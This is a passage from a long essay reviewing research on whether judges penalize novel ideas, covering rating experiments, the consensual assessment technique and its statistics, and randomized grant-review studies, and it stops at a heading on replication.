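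The investors may have been acting rationally, since a good average is less reliable when the reviews vary widely. But in a survey by Carson and colleagues, biomedical researchers preferred projects that divided reviewers, so people don't always treat disagreement as a warning.

Johnson told Swift in *We already knew there's a bias against creativity* that the average effect across the studies was 0.63 standard deviations. By his account, about three quarters of highly novel ideas cause more disagreement than the average conventional one. This could be consistent with the much smaller-sounding 7.28% from the *Shark Tank* study, because an effect size of this kind can be large when the difference is small but consistent. If the 7.28% refers to the standard deviation, a spread of 1.50 points in the ratings would become 1.61, a change few investors would notice on a graph.

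### Failing to notice that an idea is original

People can also underestimate how novel an idea is. In *Idea evaluation*, Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford (2007) had 181 undergraduates act as a manager at an advertising agency. The students read emails between the members of six teams, who were planning campaigns for a health club or for spring-break holidays. The researchers had designed each campaign to have low, medium or high originality, with target scores of 1.5, 3 and 4.5 on a five-point scale. The students tended to rate the highly original campaigns too low. Their ratings missed the target by an average of 1.23 points for these campaigns, compared with 0.83 for the moderately original ones and 0.91 for the unoriginal ones.

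Some of this error comes from the scale, which leaves far more room below 4.5 than above it. But the unoriginal campaigns have the same problem in reverse, so the scale doesn't explain the extra 0.32 points of error on the original ones. One possible explanation is that the students were right. In the published example of a highly original campaign, the team offers members points towards gift certificates and a discount on the joining fee for bringing a friend. One team member recalls a similar offer at his old gym, and another has seen such incentives before. Three psychologists had rated the underlying ideas as highly original, but a student might reasonably disagree.

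The study is more persuasive about what makes the error larger or smaller. When the emails contained no irrelevant chatter, students who first wrote a short report on the idea's originality were off by 0.91 points on the highly original campaigns, compared with 1.29 in the other conditions. The largest error, 1.70, came from students who had no training about creativity, read emails full of distractions, and wrote about the team's overall performance instead. Judges may need a reason to look for what is new, especially in a long document with other things to assess.

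Underrating an idea's originality is different from penalizing it for being novel. A judge who underrates originality gives an idea too little credit when originality is supposed to be rewarded, but a judge who doesn't notice that an idea is strange can't mark it down for that.

### Why familiar ideas seem better

People tend to like something more after repeated exposure to it, even if they don't remember having seen it. Psychologists have known about this *mere exposure effect* since the 1960s. Greul, Schweisfurth and Raasch (2023), in *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?*, tested it on ideas. They first asked 210 employees of a large car manufacturer to rate ten ideas and say how familiar each one was. The familiar ideas scored higher, but this could be because good ideas circulate more. Each employee then rated a randomly chosen one of the ten again. The average rating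 rose from 2.59 to 3.57 out of 5, but the study had no control group, and people may use a scale differently after practice.

Their laboratory experiment avoids both problems. Each of 283 students read an idea about bicycles, spent a few minutes on puzzles and then rated either that idea or a different one that earlier students had judged about equally good. Students rated an idea about 0.44 points higher on a seven-point scale if they had already seen it. Nothing about the idea had changed, so this is good evidence that familiarity alone can raise a score.

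One common explanation is *processing fluency*, in which people take in a familiar idea more easily and mistake that ease for merit. Familiarity may also reduce uncertainty, or suggest that other people approve of the idea. Greul and colleagues did not measure which of these explained their results. A second reading might also help people understand an idea, which would make their first, lower rating the less accurate one. Either way, a judge who sees a strange idea only once may underrate it.

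Another account is that people's reactions depend on how well a thing fits an existing category. A slight mismatch makes people curious, and they enjoy making sense of it, but a severe mismatch violates their expectations and is unpleasant. If so, people should like moderate novelty best, and there is some evidence that they do. *An integrative model of new product evaluation* analysed 49,835 reviews of 147 films and found that ratings rose with perceived novelty up to a point and then fell. For films by directors with a high reputation, the decline began at a lower level of novelty and was steeper.

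People sometimes favour ideas that score high for novelty. In the group exercise reported in *Linking the Divergent and Convergent Processes of Collaborative Creativity*, participants could vote for ideas as they emerged. The odds of receiving a vote were 1.77 times as high for ideas that scored 4 or 5 for novelty as for ideas that scored lower.

A preference for moderate novelty could reconcile these results, because each experiment may have tested a different range of novelty. But it could reconcile almost any results, because there is no common scale for comparing the novelty of a sandwich with that of a self-driving car. A researcher can therefore assume that the novelty in any experiment was above or below the preferred level, whichever fits the finding. Reis and colleagues propose a better test, which is to vary the degree of novelty within one experiment and see whether the attraction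 fades as novelty increases.

### A lower average or a wider spread

When grant reviewers are uncertain about a novel idea, their scores may vary more or be lower on average, according to *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*.

The evidence that people rate novel ideas lower on average is mixed. Mueller and colleagues compared judges in two states of mind, not novel ideas with conventional ones, so their experiments don't measure a novelty penalty. Johnson told Swift that the novel ideas in his studies scored a little lower on average, but those ideas may have been a little worse. In *The Originality Ostrich Effect*, a set of studies with 7,940 participants, people who tried to be novel produced ideas that others rated lower, but these ideas may also have been worse. Only the bicycle experiment changed how familiar the same ideas were and found different average ratings.

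The wider spread in ratings of novel ideas appeared more consistently than the lower average, but may partly result from it. Johnson argues that the wider spread can't be a statistical by-product, because spread normally grows with the average and here it grew as the average fell. But rating scales have a maximum, so if conventional ideas average 6 out of 7, a rating can be at most one point above the average, compared with two points for novel ideas that average 5.

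A wider spread in judges' scores can affect which ideas are accepted even if no judge dislikes novelty, and the effect depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose three independent judges score ideas on a ten-point scale and every idea averages 6, with a standard deviation of 1 for conventional ideas and 1.5 for novel ones. If a score below 5 from any judge is enough to reject an idea, about 60% of conventional ideas pass but only 42% of novel ones. If a score above 7.5 from any judge is enough to accept an idea, 19% of conventional ideas are accepted and 40% of novel ones.

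Adding judges reduces only the error that comes from the spread in their scores. That error shrinks with the square root of the number of judges, so an idea whose scores have $k$ times the standard deviation needs $k^2$ times as many judges for equal precision. Based on the *Shark Tank* figure, a panel of 20 would need only three more people. If judges disagree because they are comparing the idea to different things, asking each of them what it reminded them of may be more useful than adding judges.

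Some of the spread may also come from individual judges, who can score the same text differently on different occasions. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) notes that this inconsistency grows as the task gets harder.

If novel ideas get low scores on average, the way people judge them needs to change. Showing people an idea more than once, or asking them to consider its originality before they score it, might help. Telling them that novelty is welcome is more questionable, because the imaginary restaurant changed what the hospitality workers were judging. A bizarre sandwich is worth more to customers who came for one.

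### Students, online raters and short descriptions

The main strength of these experiments is random assignment, which lets researchers identify what caused a difference in ratings. They can show, for example, that students rated an idea higher because they had read it a few minutes earlier. Researchers studying real decisions can rarely isolate a cause this way. But the participants were mostly students or people recruited online, with no special knowledge and nothing at stake. Some studies used employees or investors but asked them about hypothetical cases. None of the participants had to defend a choice to a boss or live with a failure, and either pressure could make a judge more cautious.

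Short descriptions may also exaggerate the disadvantage of a new idea. The World Economic Forum (2020) describes research by Berg in which people's most promising early idea was consistently the one they had ranked second. These ideas were more abstract than the ones ranked first, and Berg concludes that people value concreteness too much at that stage. Readers can fill in the details of a familiar product themselves, but a two-sentence summary of something unfamiliar is bound to be vague, so showing a prototype might reduce the disadvantage.

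In these respects, the laboratory experiments are more like rating AI outputs than reviewing grant proposals, although most participants scored one idea at a time instead of choosing between two.

The ideas were also fairly tame. Anyone can understand a cooling shoe or an odd sandwich from a one-sentence description, even if they doubt that it will sell. Johnson acknowledges that he had too little data to know whether exceptionally creative ideas cause the same disagreement. None of these experiments tested anything close to a gravitational-wave detector that takes specialists months to understand.

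## Expert panels that rate creativity: the consensual assessment technique

Most judges in the laboratory experiments were students or people found online. Psychologists who study creativity often ask people who know the field instead. Their standard method is the *consensual assessment technique* (CAT), in which several people familiar with a kind of work rate it independently and the researcher averages their scores. The social psychologist Teresa Amabile set out the method in 1982, and researchers have since applied it to poems, collages, music, fashion drawings and engineering designs. Some call it the gold standard for measuring creativity. It is a good way to find out whether judges agree, but they can all be wrong about a strange piece of work even when they agree.

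### How a panel rates creativity

Amabile studied how people's surroundings affect their creativity, so she needed to compare what people made under different conditions. Most existing tests treated creativity as a lasting trait, and many of them relied on the test designer's own notion of what was creative. Amabile relied on people who know the field. By her working definition, a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, describe the procedure:

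1. The researcher sets an open-ended task that needs little special skill, such as making a paper collage or writing a short poem.
2. The researcher recruits judges with roughly equal experience of that kind of work. They don't have to be creative themselves, but they must know the work well enough to have formed their own sense of what is good. Many people can judge a collage, and far fewer can judge physics.
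3. Each judge rates the items alone. The researcher supplies no definition of creativity and no training, and doesn't let the judges confer.
4. The judges compare the items with one another, not with the best work they have ever seen.
5. Each judge sees the items in a different random order. If everyone used the same order, the order itself could make their scores agree.
6. If the task is new, the judges also rate technical skill and, where it makes sense, visual appeal. The researcher can then check that "creativity" isn't just another name for these.
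7. The researcher calculates how far the judges agree and, if they agree well enough, uses each item's average score.

The technique deliberately gives judges no definition of creativity. Baer (2008), in *Divergent Thinking Tests Have Problems, But This Is Not the Solution*, objects to defining creativity for judges or training them to score it, because high agreement may then show only that the judges can follow instructions.

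### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers usually report agreement as *Cronbach's alpha*, which estimates the reliability of the panel's average score. If there are $k$ judges who spread their scores about equally widely, and the average correlation between two judges is $\bar{r}$, then

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{r}}.$$

With ten judges and an average correlation of 0.3 between them, alpha is 3/3.7, or about 0.81. Researchers usually want at least 0.7, so this panel passes, although any two of its members agree only loosely. At the same average correlation, alpha would be 0.46 for two judges and 0.98 for a hundred. Larger panels have a higher alpha because the judges' individual quirks tend to cancel out.

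Quirks that all the judges share don't cancel out. Suppose that the true quality of the works has a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the judges' separate errors are just large enough to produce the correlation of 0.3. Half of the works are strange but as good as the rest. If every judge takes 1 point off each strange work, the average correlation between judges rises to 0.35 and the panel's reliability to 0.84, because the judges now also agree about which works to mark down. But the correlation between the panel's average and true quality falls from 0.90 to 0.82. Strange works make up half of the true top tenth but only about 16% of the panel's top tenth.

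The penalty can also lower reliability, for example if the strange works are better than the others and the penalty hides the difference. Either way, reliability doesn't show whether there is a penalty.

To test whether the scores are valid, researchers have to compare them with something other than the scores of other judges, and few seem to have done so. Haiying Long and Jue Wang reviewed 84 studies that used this kind of assessment. According to the University of Kansas' *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid*, most of the studies focused on whether the judges were consistent, and they were about 70% of the time. The studies rarely showed whether judges gave a work a high score because they found it creative or because they liked it, so if people like what is familiar, that preference would go unnoticed.

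None of this shows that CAT panels penalise strange work. They might even favour it, because the judges rate creativity, and raters in other studies mostly took creativity to mean novelty.

### Poets, writers and students

Reliable judges are not always accurate, because two groups can each agree internally and still give different scores. In Amabile's early work, artists and psychologists rated collages by 22 girls. The judges within each group agreed well enough, but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was only 0.44.

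In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2008), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues gave 205 college students ten minutes to write a SciFaiku, a very short science fiction poem modelled on haiku. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2009), Kaufman, Baer and Cole did the same with 203 short stories, also written in ten minutes. The experts this time were ten writers with experience of reading student work.

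| | Poems | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of 10 experts | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Reliability of 106 students | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Estimated reliability of 10 students | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between experts' and students' averages | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Individual students hardly agreed with one another. The alpha values imply an average correlation of about 0.12 between two students rating poems, compared with 0.33 between two poets. The large number of students still made their average very reliable, but it correlated only weakly with the poets' average. Random error explains almost none of this gap, since the correlation would rise only to about 0.24 if both averages were perfectly reliable. Adding more students would have measured what students find creative in a poem more precisely, but that would still differ from what poets find creative.

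The study doesn't show which group was right. Kaufman and Baer treat the experts as the standard because the case for the CAT's validity depends on the judges' expertise. They suggest that students' ratings came closer to the experts' on stories than on poems because most people read more fiction than poetry. This is plausible, but two kinds of writing are too few to test it well.

It is also unclear who counts as an expert on SciFaiku. In a later review, Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, criticised an early study of cinquains, a five-line form common in elementary schools, because few working poets write them. The same objection applies to poems about science fiction in the style of haiku. (The poets also seemed harsher, with an average score of 3.09 compared with the students' 4.47. But the scale supposedly ran from 1 to 6, and the students' average for one poem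 was 6.88, so the two groups may not have used the same scale.)

People with some experience tend to agree more closely with experts. In studies that Kaufman and Baer review, talented high school writers' ratings correlated with those of experts at 0.78 for poems and 0.77 for stories. Brief training may also help. Five people with a background in psychology looked at drawings alongside artists' scores for them, then rated 20 new drawings. Their ratings of overall creativity correlated with the artists' at 0.90. The study was small, but it suggests that people can learn to predict expert taste from scored examples, presumably picking up the experts' prejudices as well.

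The choice of judges may matter more for unusual work. In a study of student art, experts and novices tended to agree about figurative pictures but differed widely in how much they liked abstract ones. People with intermediate experience fell in between. Judges' own originality may also affect their scores, though the evidence conflicts. In one study, more original judges gave higher ratings to more original products, while an older study suggested that very creative judges gave lower ratings.

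### Repairing the scores

Researchers who say they used the CAT may have done different things. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, found studies with between two and 134 judges and rating scales of three to ten points. In one study, two judges rated 439 engineering designs. In another data set, each judge seems to have scored about 3,564 responses. The method requires judges to compare the items with one another, which nobody can do with thousands of them. Cseh and Jeffries knew of no CAT study that had examined how many items a judge can handle. A tired judge would probably fall back on first impressions, which may be least reliable for work that takes effort to understand.

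Judges can be consistent without agreeing. If one judge always scores two points higher than another, Cronbach's alpha treats the pair as perfectly consistent. This does no harm when both judges rate every item. When different judges rate different items, however, a work can lose two points just because it went to the stricter judge.

*Judge response theory*, which Myszkowski and Storme proposed in 2019, deals with this problem by estimating the habits of each judge along with the creativity of each work. It adapts *item response theory*, a set of statistical models for tests in which some questions are harder or more informative than others. Here, the judges take the place of the questions. In one common version, the probability that judge $j$ gives work $i$ a score of at least $m$ is

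$$P(X_{ij} \ge m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_{jm})}}.$$

The work's creativity is $\theta_i$. The threshold $b_{jm}$ is how creative a work must be to have an even chance of getting at least $m$ from this judge, so strict judges have high thresholds. $a_j$ measures how sharply the judge distinguishes more creative works from less creative ones. The researcher estimates all of these from the scores. A judge's strictness then no longer lowers a work's estimated creativity, and judges who score almost at random have less influence on the estimate. Myszkowski (2024), in *Item Response Theory for Creativity Measurement*, notes that such models are still largely absent from curricula, textbooks and popular statistical software.

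The model can't remove a penalty that every judge applies, because it estimates creativity only from the judges' scores. Suppose instead that nine of the ten judges in the earlier example take a point off strange works and the tenth does not. The tenth judge's scores are slightly more accurate, but they correlate at only 0.29 with each of the other judges' scores, which correlate at 0.35 with one another. The model will therefore treat the most accurate judge as the least discerning and give that judge's scores less weight. To avoid this, a researcher would need outside information, such as a separate measure of each work's novelty or a record of how well it performed.

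Averaging can also hide a work that some judges admire and others reject. *Is Curiosity Killed by the CAT?* re-examined the ratings of imaginary creatures that 872 American eighth-graders had drawn and described. Two teams of three teaching artists had each scored about half of the creatures, with a reliability of about 0.9. Two judges gave one student's creature, a book called Smile, 4 out of 5 and the third gave it 1. Its average was 3, the same as if all three had given it a 3.

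The paper proposes sorting works by how much the judges disagree as well as by their average scores, and then asking the judges for their reasons. This would help a researcher find bold work, but also confusing or unfinished work. With only three judges per creature and hundreds of creatures, some large disagreements will arise by chance. The students were supposed to invent a creature, so the judge who gave the book a 1 may have had a good reason.

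Overall reliability can be high despite these disputes because it is measured across the whole set of works. If judges disagree more about novel work, as they did in the *Shark Tank* study, their ratings of a set with only a few novel items can still have excellent reliability.

### Ten-minute poems and new styles

CAT studies mostly use work by students and children. This suited Amabile's purpose because she wanted to see the effect of people's surroundings, and large differences in skill would have obscured it. Hennessey and colleagues tell judges to compare the items with one another because the participants' work will usually be far less creative than the greatest work in the field.

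Creativity researchers call everyday creativity "little-c" and the kind that wins Nobel Prizes "Big-C." A clever SciFaiku by a student is little-c. Judges may find it surprising, but they know what a short poem is and roughly what makes one good. A work that founds a new style may not meet the standards judges have learned, and people may come to value it only after those standards change. A panel's success in judging the first kind of work is weak evidence of how well it would judge the second.

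Including better and worse work wouldn't necessarily fix this. Kaufman and colleagues expect a wider range of creativity to increase agreement, both among judges and between experts and novices, but that could happen simply because everyone can tell a very bad story from a very good one. To learn about new styles, researchers would have to include works that are equally good but differ in how unfamiliar they are.

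Scores from different panels aren't comparable. As Baer notes, a poem might seem highly creative in a dull set and not very creative in a set full of original poems. The score of a work without precedent would therefore depend on the other works in its set.

Finding judges may be harder still, because the CAT calls for people familiar with the kind of work, and no one is familiar with something unprecedented. Kaufman and Baer discuss tasks with no obvious experts, such as writing captions for photographs or designing T-shirts, and consider creativity ratings for them more tentative. Ordinary people know what a good T-shirt looks like, but there may be no suitable panel for a design so new that even specialists don't understand it.

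Researchers can be tempted to choose judges who agree. In Hickey's study of children's musical compositions, three composers disagreed so much that their ratings were unusable, while music teachers and theorists agreed with one another. Three composers are too few to show that composers in general disagree. But if people who make new music have more varied tastes, accepting only consistent panels will favour judges with a settled idea of what music should be.

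### Can a whole field be wrong?

Baer answers doubts about whether experts judge creativity accurately by arguing that the experts in a field define what is creative in it, so a psychologist who disagrees with their consensus is wrong. Nobel committees, for example, don't use a psychologist's checklist or give the public a vote. In his view, if poets consistently mark down a certain kind of poem, that kind of poem is less creative, and the 1-point penalty in the earlier example need not be an error.

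No instrument measures a poem's creativity without a reader, and experts decide which poems get published and win prizes. The opinion of ten poets is therefore a sensible standard for a researcher who wants to know which of two groups of students wrote more creative poems.

Baer's definition has odd consequences for work that a field recognises late. In 1862, Emily Dickinson sent some poems to the critic Thomas Wentworth Higginson, who advised her to wait before publishing. Only a handful appeared in her lifetime. Higginson helped edit the first collection, published in 1890, four years after her death, and even then the editors tidied up some of her rhymes and punctuation. If a panel of ten critics had agreed with him in 1862, Baer's definition would imply that the poems were not very creative then and became creative after her death, when she could no longer change them.

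Reputations also fall. Critics and collectors in nineteenth-century France greatly admired the painter Ernest Meissonier, but he was relatively obscure by the mid-twentieth century. A defender of the definition can accept both cases by saying, as Hennessey and colleagues do, that creativity depends on time and place. But the definition then shares the drawback of Morris Stein's, that a group can never overlook a creative work.

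The definition is least convincing where there is another way to measure quality, such as the simulator that computed the sensitivity of the gravitational-wave detectors. Sensitivity and creativity are different things, but a creativity score that doesn't measure sensitivity would be of little use to someone choosing which detector to build.

Kaufman and Baer also make a weaker claim, that experts are usually the best judges available at any given time. They accept its limits for work that transforms a field, which may have to wait for a new generation, and they see the irony in asking experts to judge creations that might change the rules that give those experts their standing. The weaker claim could well be true even if experts miss most breakthroughs, because other judges might miss more of them or back many more failures.

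Unlike the definition, the weaker claim can be tested. Researchers could store the ratings of several kinds of panel and check years later which panel best predicted the works people came to value. They would have to wait a long time, since novel scientific papers tend to gain recognition late. A later change of opinion also wouldn't prove that the first judges were biased, because they may have lacked evidence that emerged later. The researchers would also need work that people continue to use or read, so they couldn't use most poems that students wrote in ten minutes for course credit.

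## Experiments in grant review

Grant reviewers decide which research gets done, so a novelty penalty would do more harm in their work than in the rating of student poems. It is also harder to study, because funders usually choose reviewers to suit each proposal. When a novel proposal gets a low score, the cause may be its novelty, its quality or the choice of reviewers. To rule out the choice of reviewers as a cause, Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl worked with a leading US medical school to assign them at random, and reported the results in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016).

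### How the experiment worked

The school was funding research on an endocrine disease, and the first round asked only for ideas. The call for proposals named the disease but no existing approach to it. The school received 150 single-author proposals, which averaged about six pages. Twelve winners each received $2,500 and better odds in a second round worth $1 million.

The reviewers were 142 members of the school's faculty, with an average of 101 publications each. About a third had published on the disease, and another third had a co-author who had. Administrators divided the proposals at random into ten blocks of 15 and gave each reviewer one block, which produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. The process was triple-blind, meaning reviewers and authors didn't know each other's identities and reviewers didn't know who the other reviewers were. Each reviewer rated a proposal's impact on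 "disease care, patients, or research" from 1 to 10. The average score was 5.7, with a standard deviation of 2.6.

The team measured novelty and *intellectual distance* with the subject keywords that librarians assign to medical research. Novelty is the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Intellectual distance is greater when the keywords of a reviewer's publications overlap less with those of the proposal. The team converted both measures to percentiles, so each coefficient is the difference in score between the bottom and top of the range.

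### Reviewers were harsher on their own field

Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Scores rose by 1.10 points (standard error 0.19) from the closest pairs of reviewer and proposal to the most distant, or by 0.86 (0.33) after the team allowed for some reviewers being stricter than others. The smaller figure is about half the standard deviation that remains in the scores after removing differences between proposals and between reviewers. The rise was steady across the whole range, and about 99% of reviewers shared it, assuming that their individual slopes of score against distance follow a normal distribution with the mean and spread the team estimated.

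Because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, the team could compare scores for the same proposal from reviewers who knew more and less about its subject. Those who knew more gave lower scores, although people might expect experts to favour their own field and outsiders to be suspicious. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a proposal therefore has an advantage if nobody with direct expertise reviews it.

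Other researchers have since found the same pattern in ordinary grant review. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications. Reviewers knew who the applicants were and rated their own expertise. The most expert reviewers rated applications about 0.84 points worse on a five-point scale than the least expert. The study is weaker evidence of cause, because reviewers were not assigned at random and nearly all of them knew the field fairly well. But it found the same pattern in a different setting, using a different measure of the distance between reviewer and application, which makes the finding more credible.

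Danielle Li, however, found that NIH panels were more likely to fund applicants who were linked to panel members through citations. Those panels knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals together. A reviewer who knows a scientist's earlier work may trust that scientist to solve problems that would lead the reviewer to reject an anonymous proposal. Gallo and colleagues found some support for this, since expertise made less difference to scores when the reviewer or the applicant was senior.

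### The penalty for novelty

More novel proposals also scored lower. In the main analysis, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one (standard error 0.64), on a scale spanning nine points. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this drop. At low levels of novelty, scores rose with novelty, which fits the idea from laboratory research that people like moderate novelty best.

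This second result is much less secure than the first. The team could randomize how far a reviewer was from a proposal but not how novel the proposal was, so other differences between proposals could explain the novelty result. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) cites the experiment as showing "experimentally" that both novelty and distance can shape evaluation, but only distance was randomly assigned. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) more cautiously calls both results associations.

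To separate novelty from quality, the team controlled for each author's publications and citations, the proposal's topic, and features such as its length and number of references. The team had this information only for authors at the host university, which left 689 of the 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. At about 14 reviewers per proposal, that is roughly 49 proposals, with about ten in the most novel fifth. Novelty varies only between proposals, so 14 scores for the same proposal are not 14 independent tests of whether novelty matters, and the standard error is probably too small.

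Without controls, the coefficient is −0.25, with a standard error of 0.20, which is consistent with no penalty. (This estimate seems to come from all 2,130 pairs, because the simple correlation of −0.03 between novelty and score in the full data implies almost the same slope.) The finding therefore depends on the claim that novel proposals had other features reviewers liked, and that these hid the penalty.

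The team offers two arguments for its controls. Adding more controls generally made the estimate more negative, and it was −3.10 with a longer list. The controls also explained nearly as much of the variation in scores as a separate adjustment for every proposal would, so unmeasured differences seem to explain little. But with about 49 proposals, a long list of controls that includes topic keywords can fit most of the differences between them even if it omits the ones that matter.

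Some of the other estimates in the same model are hard to believe. Each additional figure in a proposal appears to lower its score by 1.12 points, and each additional publication by the author appears to lower it by 0.15 points, although the reviewers didn't know who the author was. Yet the simple correlation of each with the score is slightly positive. An author's publications and citations are so closely related that the model may be unable to separate their effects. These problems are a reason not to take the size of the novelty estimate literally, though they don't show that it is wrong.

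*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the study, gives a better idea of how much the size of the novelty penalty varies. It used the raw share of new keyword pairs, which ranged from 0 to 0.47, instead of percentiles. The table gives both versions' estimates as points lost per standard deviation of novelty, using the standard deviations for the full set of proposals.

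| Version | Novelty measure | Pairs | Controls | Points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Percentile | 2,130 (apparently) | None | −0.07 |
| 2012 | Raw share | 2,130 | None | −0.17 |
| 2012 | Raw share | 2,130 | Number of keywords, reviewer | −0.24 |
| 2012 | Raw share | 689 | Number of keywords, reviewer | −0.37 |
| 2016 | Percentile | 689 | Full set | −0.77 |

Every estimate is negative, but the largest is about eleven times the smallest. Without controls, the raw share may show a clearer penalty than percentiles do because it preserves the distance between very novel proposals and merely unusual ones, which percentiles compress. That would be consistent with reviewers mainly penalizing the most novel work.

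The estimate of −0.24 is perhaps the most useful, because it uses all the proposals and few controls. Boudreau and colleagues calculated that a penalty of this size would move an average proposal down about 7 places out of 150. That would make little difference to most proposals, but the NIH funds fewer than one application in six, and a proposal near the cut-off could miss out on funding by a few places.

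The call for proposals had also encouraged "out of the box" ideas, so reviewers who saw it would have known that the school wanted them. If reviewers penalized novelty, they did so despite this encouragement. The call may also have attracted some unusual but poorly thought-out proposals, which would lower the average score of novel work even if reviewers had no bias against it.

### Noise, self-interest and limited understanding

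The team tried to find out why reviewers might have marked novel proposals down. If novelty only made their impressions noisier, scores for novel proposals should have been more spread out but no lower on average. Instead, the average fell, and the spread did not grow with novelty or distance. In the *Shark Tank* study, by contrast, people disagreed more about novel business ideas.

The unchanged spread is weaker evidence against noise than it looks, and the fall in the average is better evidence. A reviewer who knows that an impression is unreliable may keep the score close to the middle of the scale, so noisier impressions need not spread the scores more widely. In the earlier example of a familiar and an unfamiliar idea, the judge's impression of the unfamiliar one varied four times as much but deserved only a quarter of the weight, so the scores for both ideas would have the same standard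 deviation, 4 points.

Self-interest could lead reviewers to favour their own field, because its success helps them, or to mark down rivals who compete for the same money. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, which rules out favouritism as the main influence but fits rivalry. The team argues against rivalry too, because scores fell steadily with closeness and did not drop sharply for the very closest work. Reviewers' seniority and gender made no clear difference.

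If self-interest explained the novelty penalty, the penalty should be larger among reviewers from the proposal's field, because novel work close to their own should threaten them most. The team tested for this interaction between novelty and distance and found no statistically significant interaction, with an estimate of −0.38 and a standard error of 1.06. But the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about −2.5 to 1.7. At the upper end, the penalty would be 1.7 points smaller among the most distant reviewers than among the closest, a difference of more than half the estimated penalty. So the experiment provides no evidence that rivalry caused the penalty, but it could easily have missed such an effect.

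The team prefers a third explanation, *bounded rationality*, the idea that people reason sensibly but with limited knowledge and attention. Experts notice more than others do about a proposal in their field, and the additional things they notice may be mostly flaws, because the possible benefits are obvious to everyone. When a proposal goes beyond what anyone knows, experts may misjudge it because they rely on knowledge that no longer applies.

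As evidence that experts notice more, the team ranked the proposals by the score of the one reviewer whose expertise was closest, and compared this with the ranking by average score. A proposal's position changed by 31.8 places on average, while two random orderings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50. Much of the change must come from relying on one person instead of 14. The team therefore adjusted the experts' scores for personal strictness and distance from the topic, and found that the experts' ranking of the best proposals moved even further from the group's. It concluded that the experts were picking up subtle differences in quality.

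The researchers did not know which proposals later succeeded, which weakens that conclusion. Gallo and colleagues also give some reason to doubt it. If experts can see real differences that others miss, they should probably agree with one another more often than less expert reviewers do. But when Gallo and colleagues treated the top 15% of applications as fundable, pairs of more expert reviewers agreed that such an application deserved funding 33% of the time, compared with 35% for less expert pairs.

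Bounded rationality is also flexible enough to fit almost any result. If experts had scored proposals in their own field higher, one could say that they noticed hidden strengths. And it doesn't easily explain why reviewers are more generous when they understand a proposal less well because it is outside their field, but harsher when the whole field lacks knowledge. The researchers raise this puzzle and suggest that novelty may involve a special kind of ambiguity. Perhaps an outsider assumes that some specialist could fill in the gaps, which nobody can assume about work without precedent.

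### Were the novel proposals worse?

The researchers admit that they cannot rule out the simpler explanation that novel proposals really have lower expected value, which would make the penalty at least partly a rational discount. They object that if reviewers were judging quality accurately, their scores for novel proposals would have varied more, because the quality of novel work varies more. But reviewers can only score the quality they perceive, and the researchers themselves doubt that anyone can tell in advance which novel proposals have a chance of great success.

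Reviewers had also rated each proposal's feasibility. In the 2012 analysis, taking these ratings into account shrank the novelty coefficient from −2.21 to −1.70, or by 23%. About a quarter of the penalty may therefore reflect a belief that novel projects were less likely to work. That belief could be correct, or it could be another result of unfamiliarity. The remaining three quarters isn't necessarily bias either, because a feasible project can still have little impact.

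Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers with more publications penalised novelty more heavily, though somewhat less when a proposal was close to their own work. They thought the smaller penalty showed that experienced specialists were better able to interpret unusual ideas in their own field. But the difference might be due to chance, since they tested many such combinations and found no effect in most.

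### Risk in mock reviews

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by writing the proposals themselves. Stephen Gallo and Karen Schmaling did this in *Peer review* (2022), using short summaries like those that NIH reviewers hear from a colleague who has read the full application. They recruited 605 people with recent experience of NIH-style review. Each person scored two summaries, one of an outstanding project with no weaknesses and one of a project with a moderate risk in the method, the lead investigator or both. NIH scores run from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

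The risky project got a worse score from 65% of reviewers when the risk lay in the investigator, 79% when it lay in the method and 88% when it lay in both. Risk also affected scores for things that had not changed. For example, reviewers rated the investigator lower when only the method was risky.

For the project without weaknesses, an innovation score one point worse multiplied the odds of a worse overall score by 2.24, with the other ratings held constant. For the three risky versions, the multiplier works out at between about 0.85 and 1.23, so innovation had almost no bearing on the overall score. Giving innovation less weight makes some sense, because a brilliant idea is worth less if it is unlikely to work, but innovation should still count when the risk is moderate.

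Gallo and Schmaling concluded that risks count for more than strengths, but they varied only the risks and kept the descriptions of the project's significance and innovation the same. The study therefore can't show how much reviewers would have rewarded a stronger idea. The risks were also more concrete than the benefits. One summary warned that if the first stage revealed serious side effects, the later stages could not go ahead, while the promised benefit was just a "high potential for translational impact". Gallo and Schmaling acknowledge that reviewers may have responded to this difference in detail. The same may happen with real proposals, because it is usually easier to say what could go wrong with an experiment than what might follow if it succeeds.

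Only 4.5% of one group of invited reviewers and 7.7% of the other responded. The median participant spent 13 minutes on the entire survey, whereas a real reviewer can read the whole application.

Every version described an equally novel project, so the experiment doesn't test for a novelty penalty. But it shows how reviewers could penalise novel work without disliking novelty. A new method often has a step that nobody has tried, and reviewers could mark the proposal down for that step and then also give it less credit for being innovative.

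### What would count as a replication

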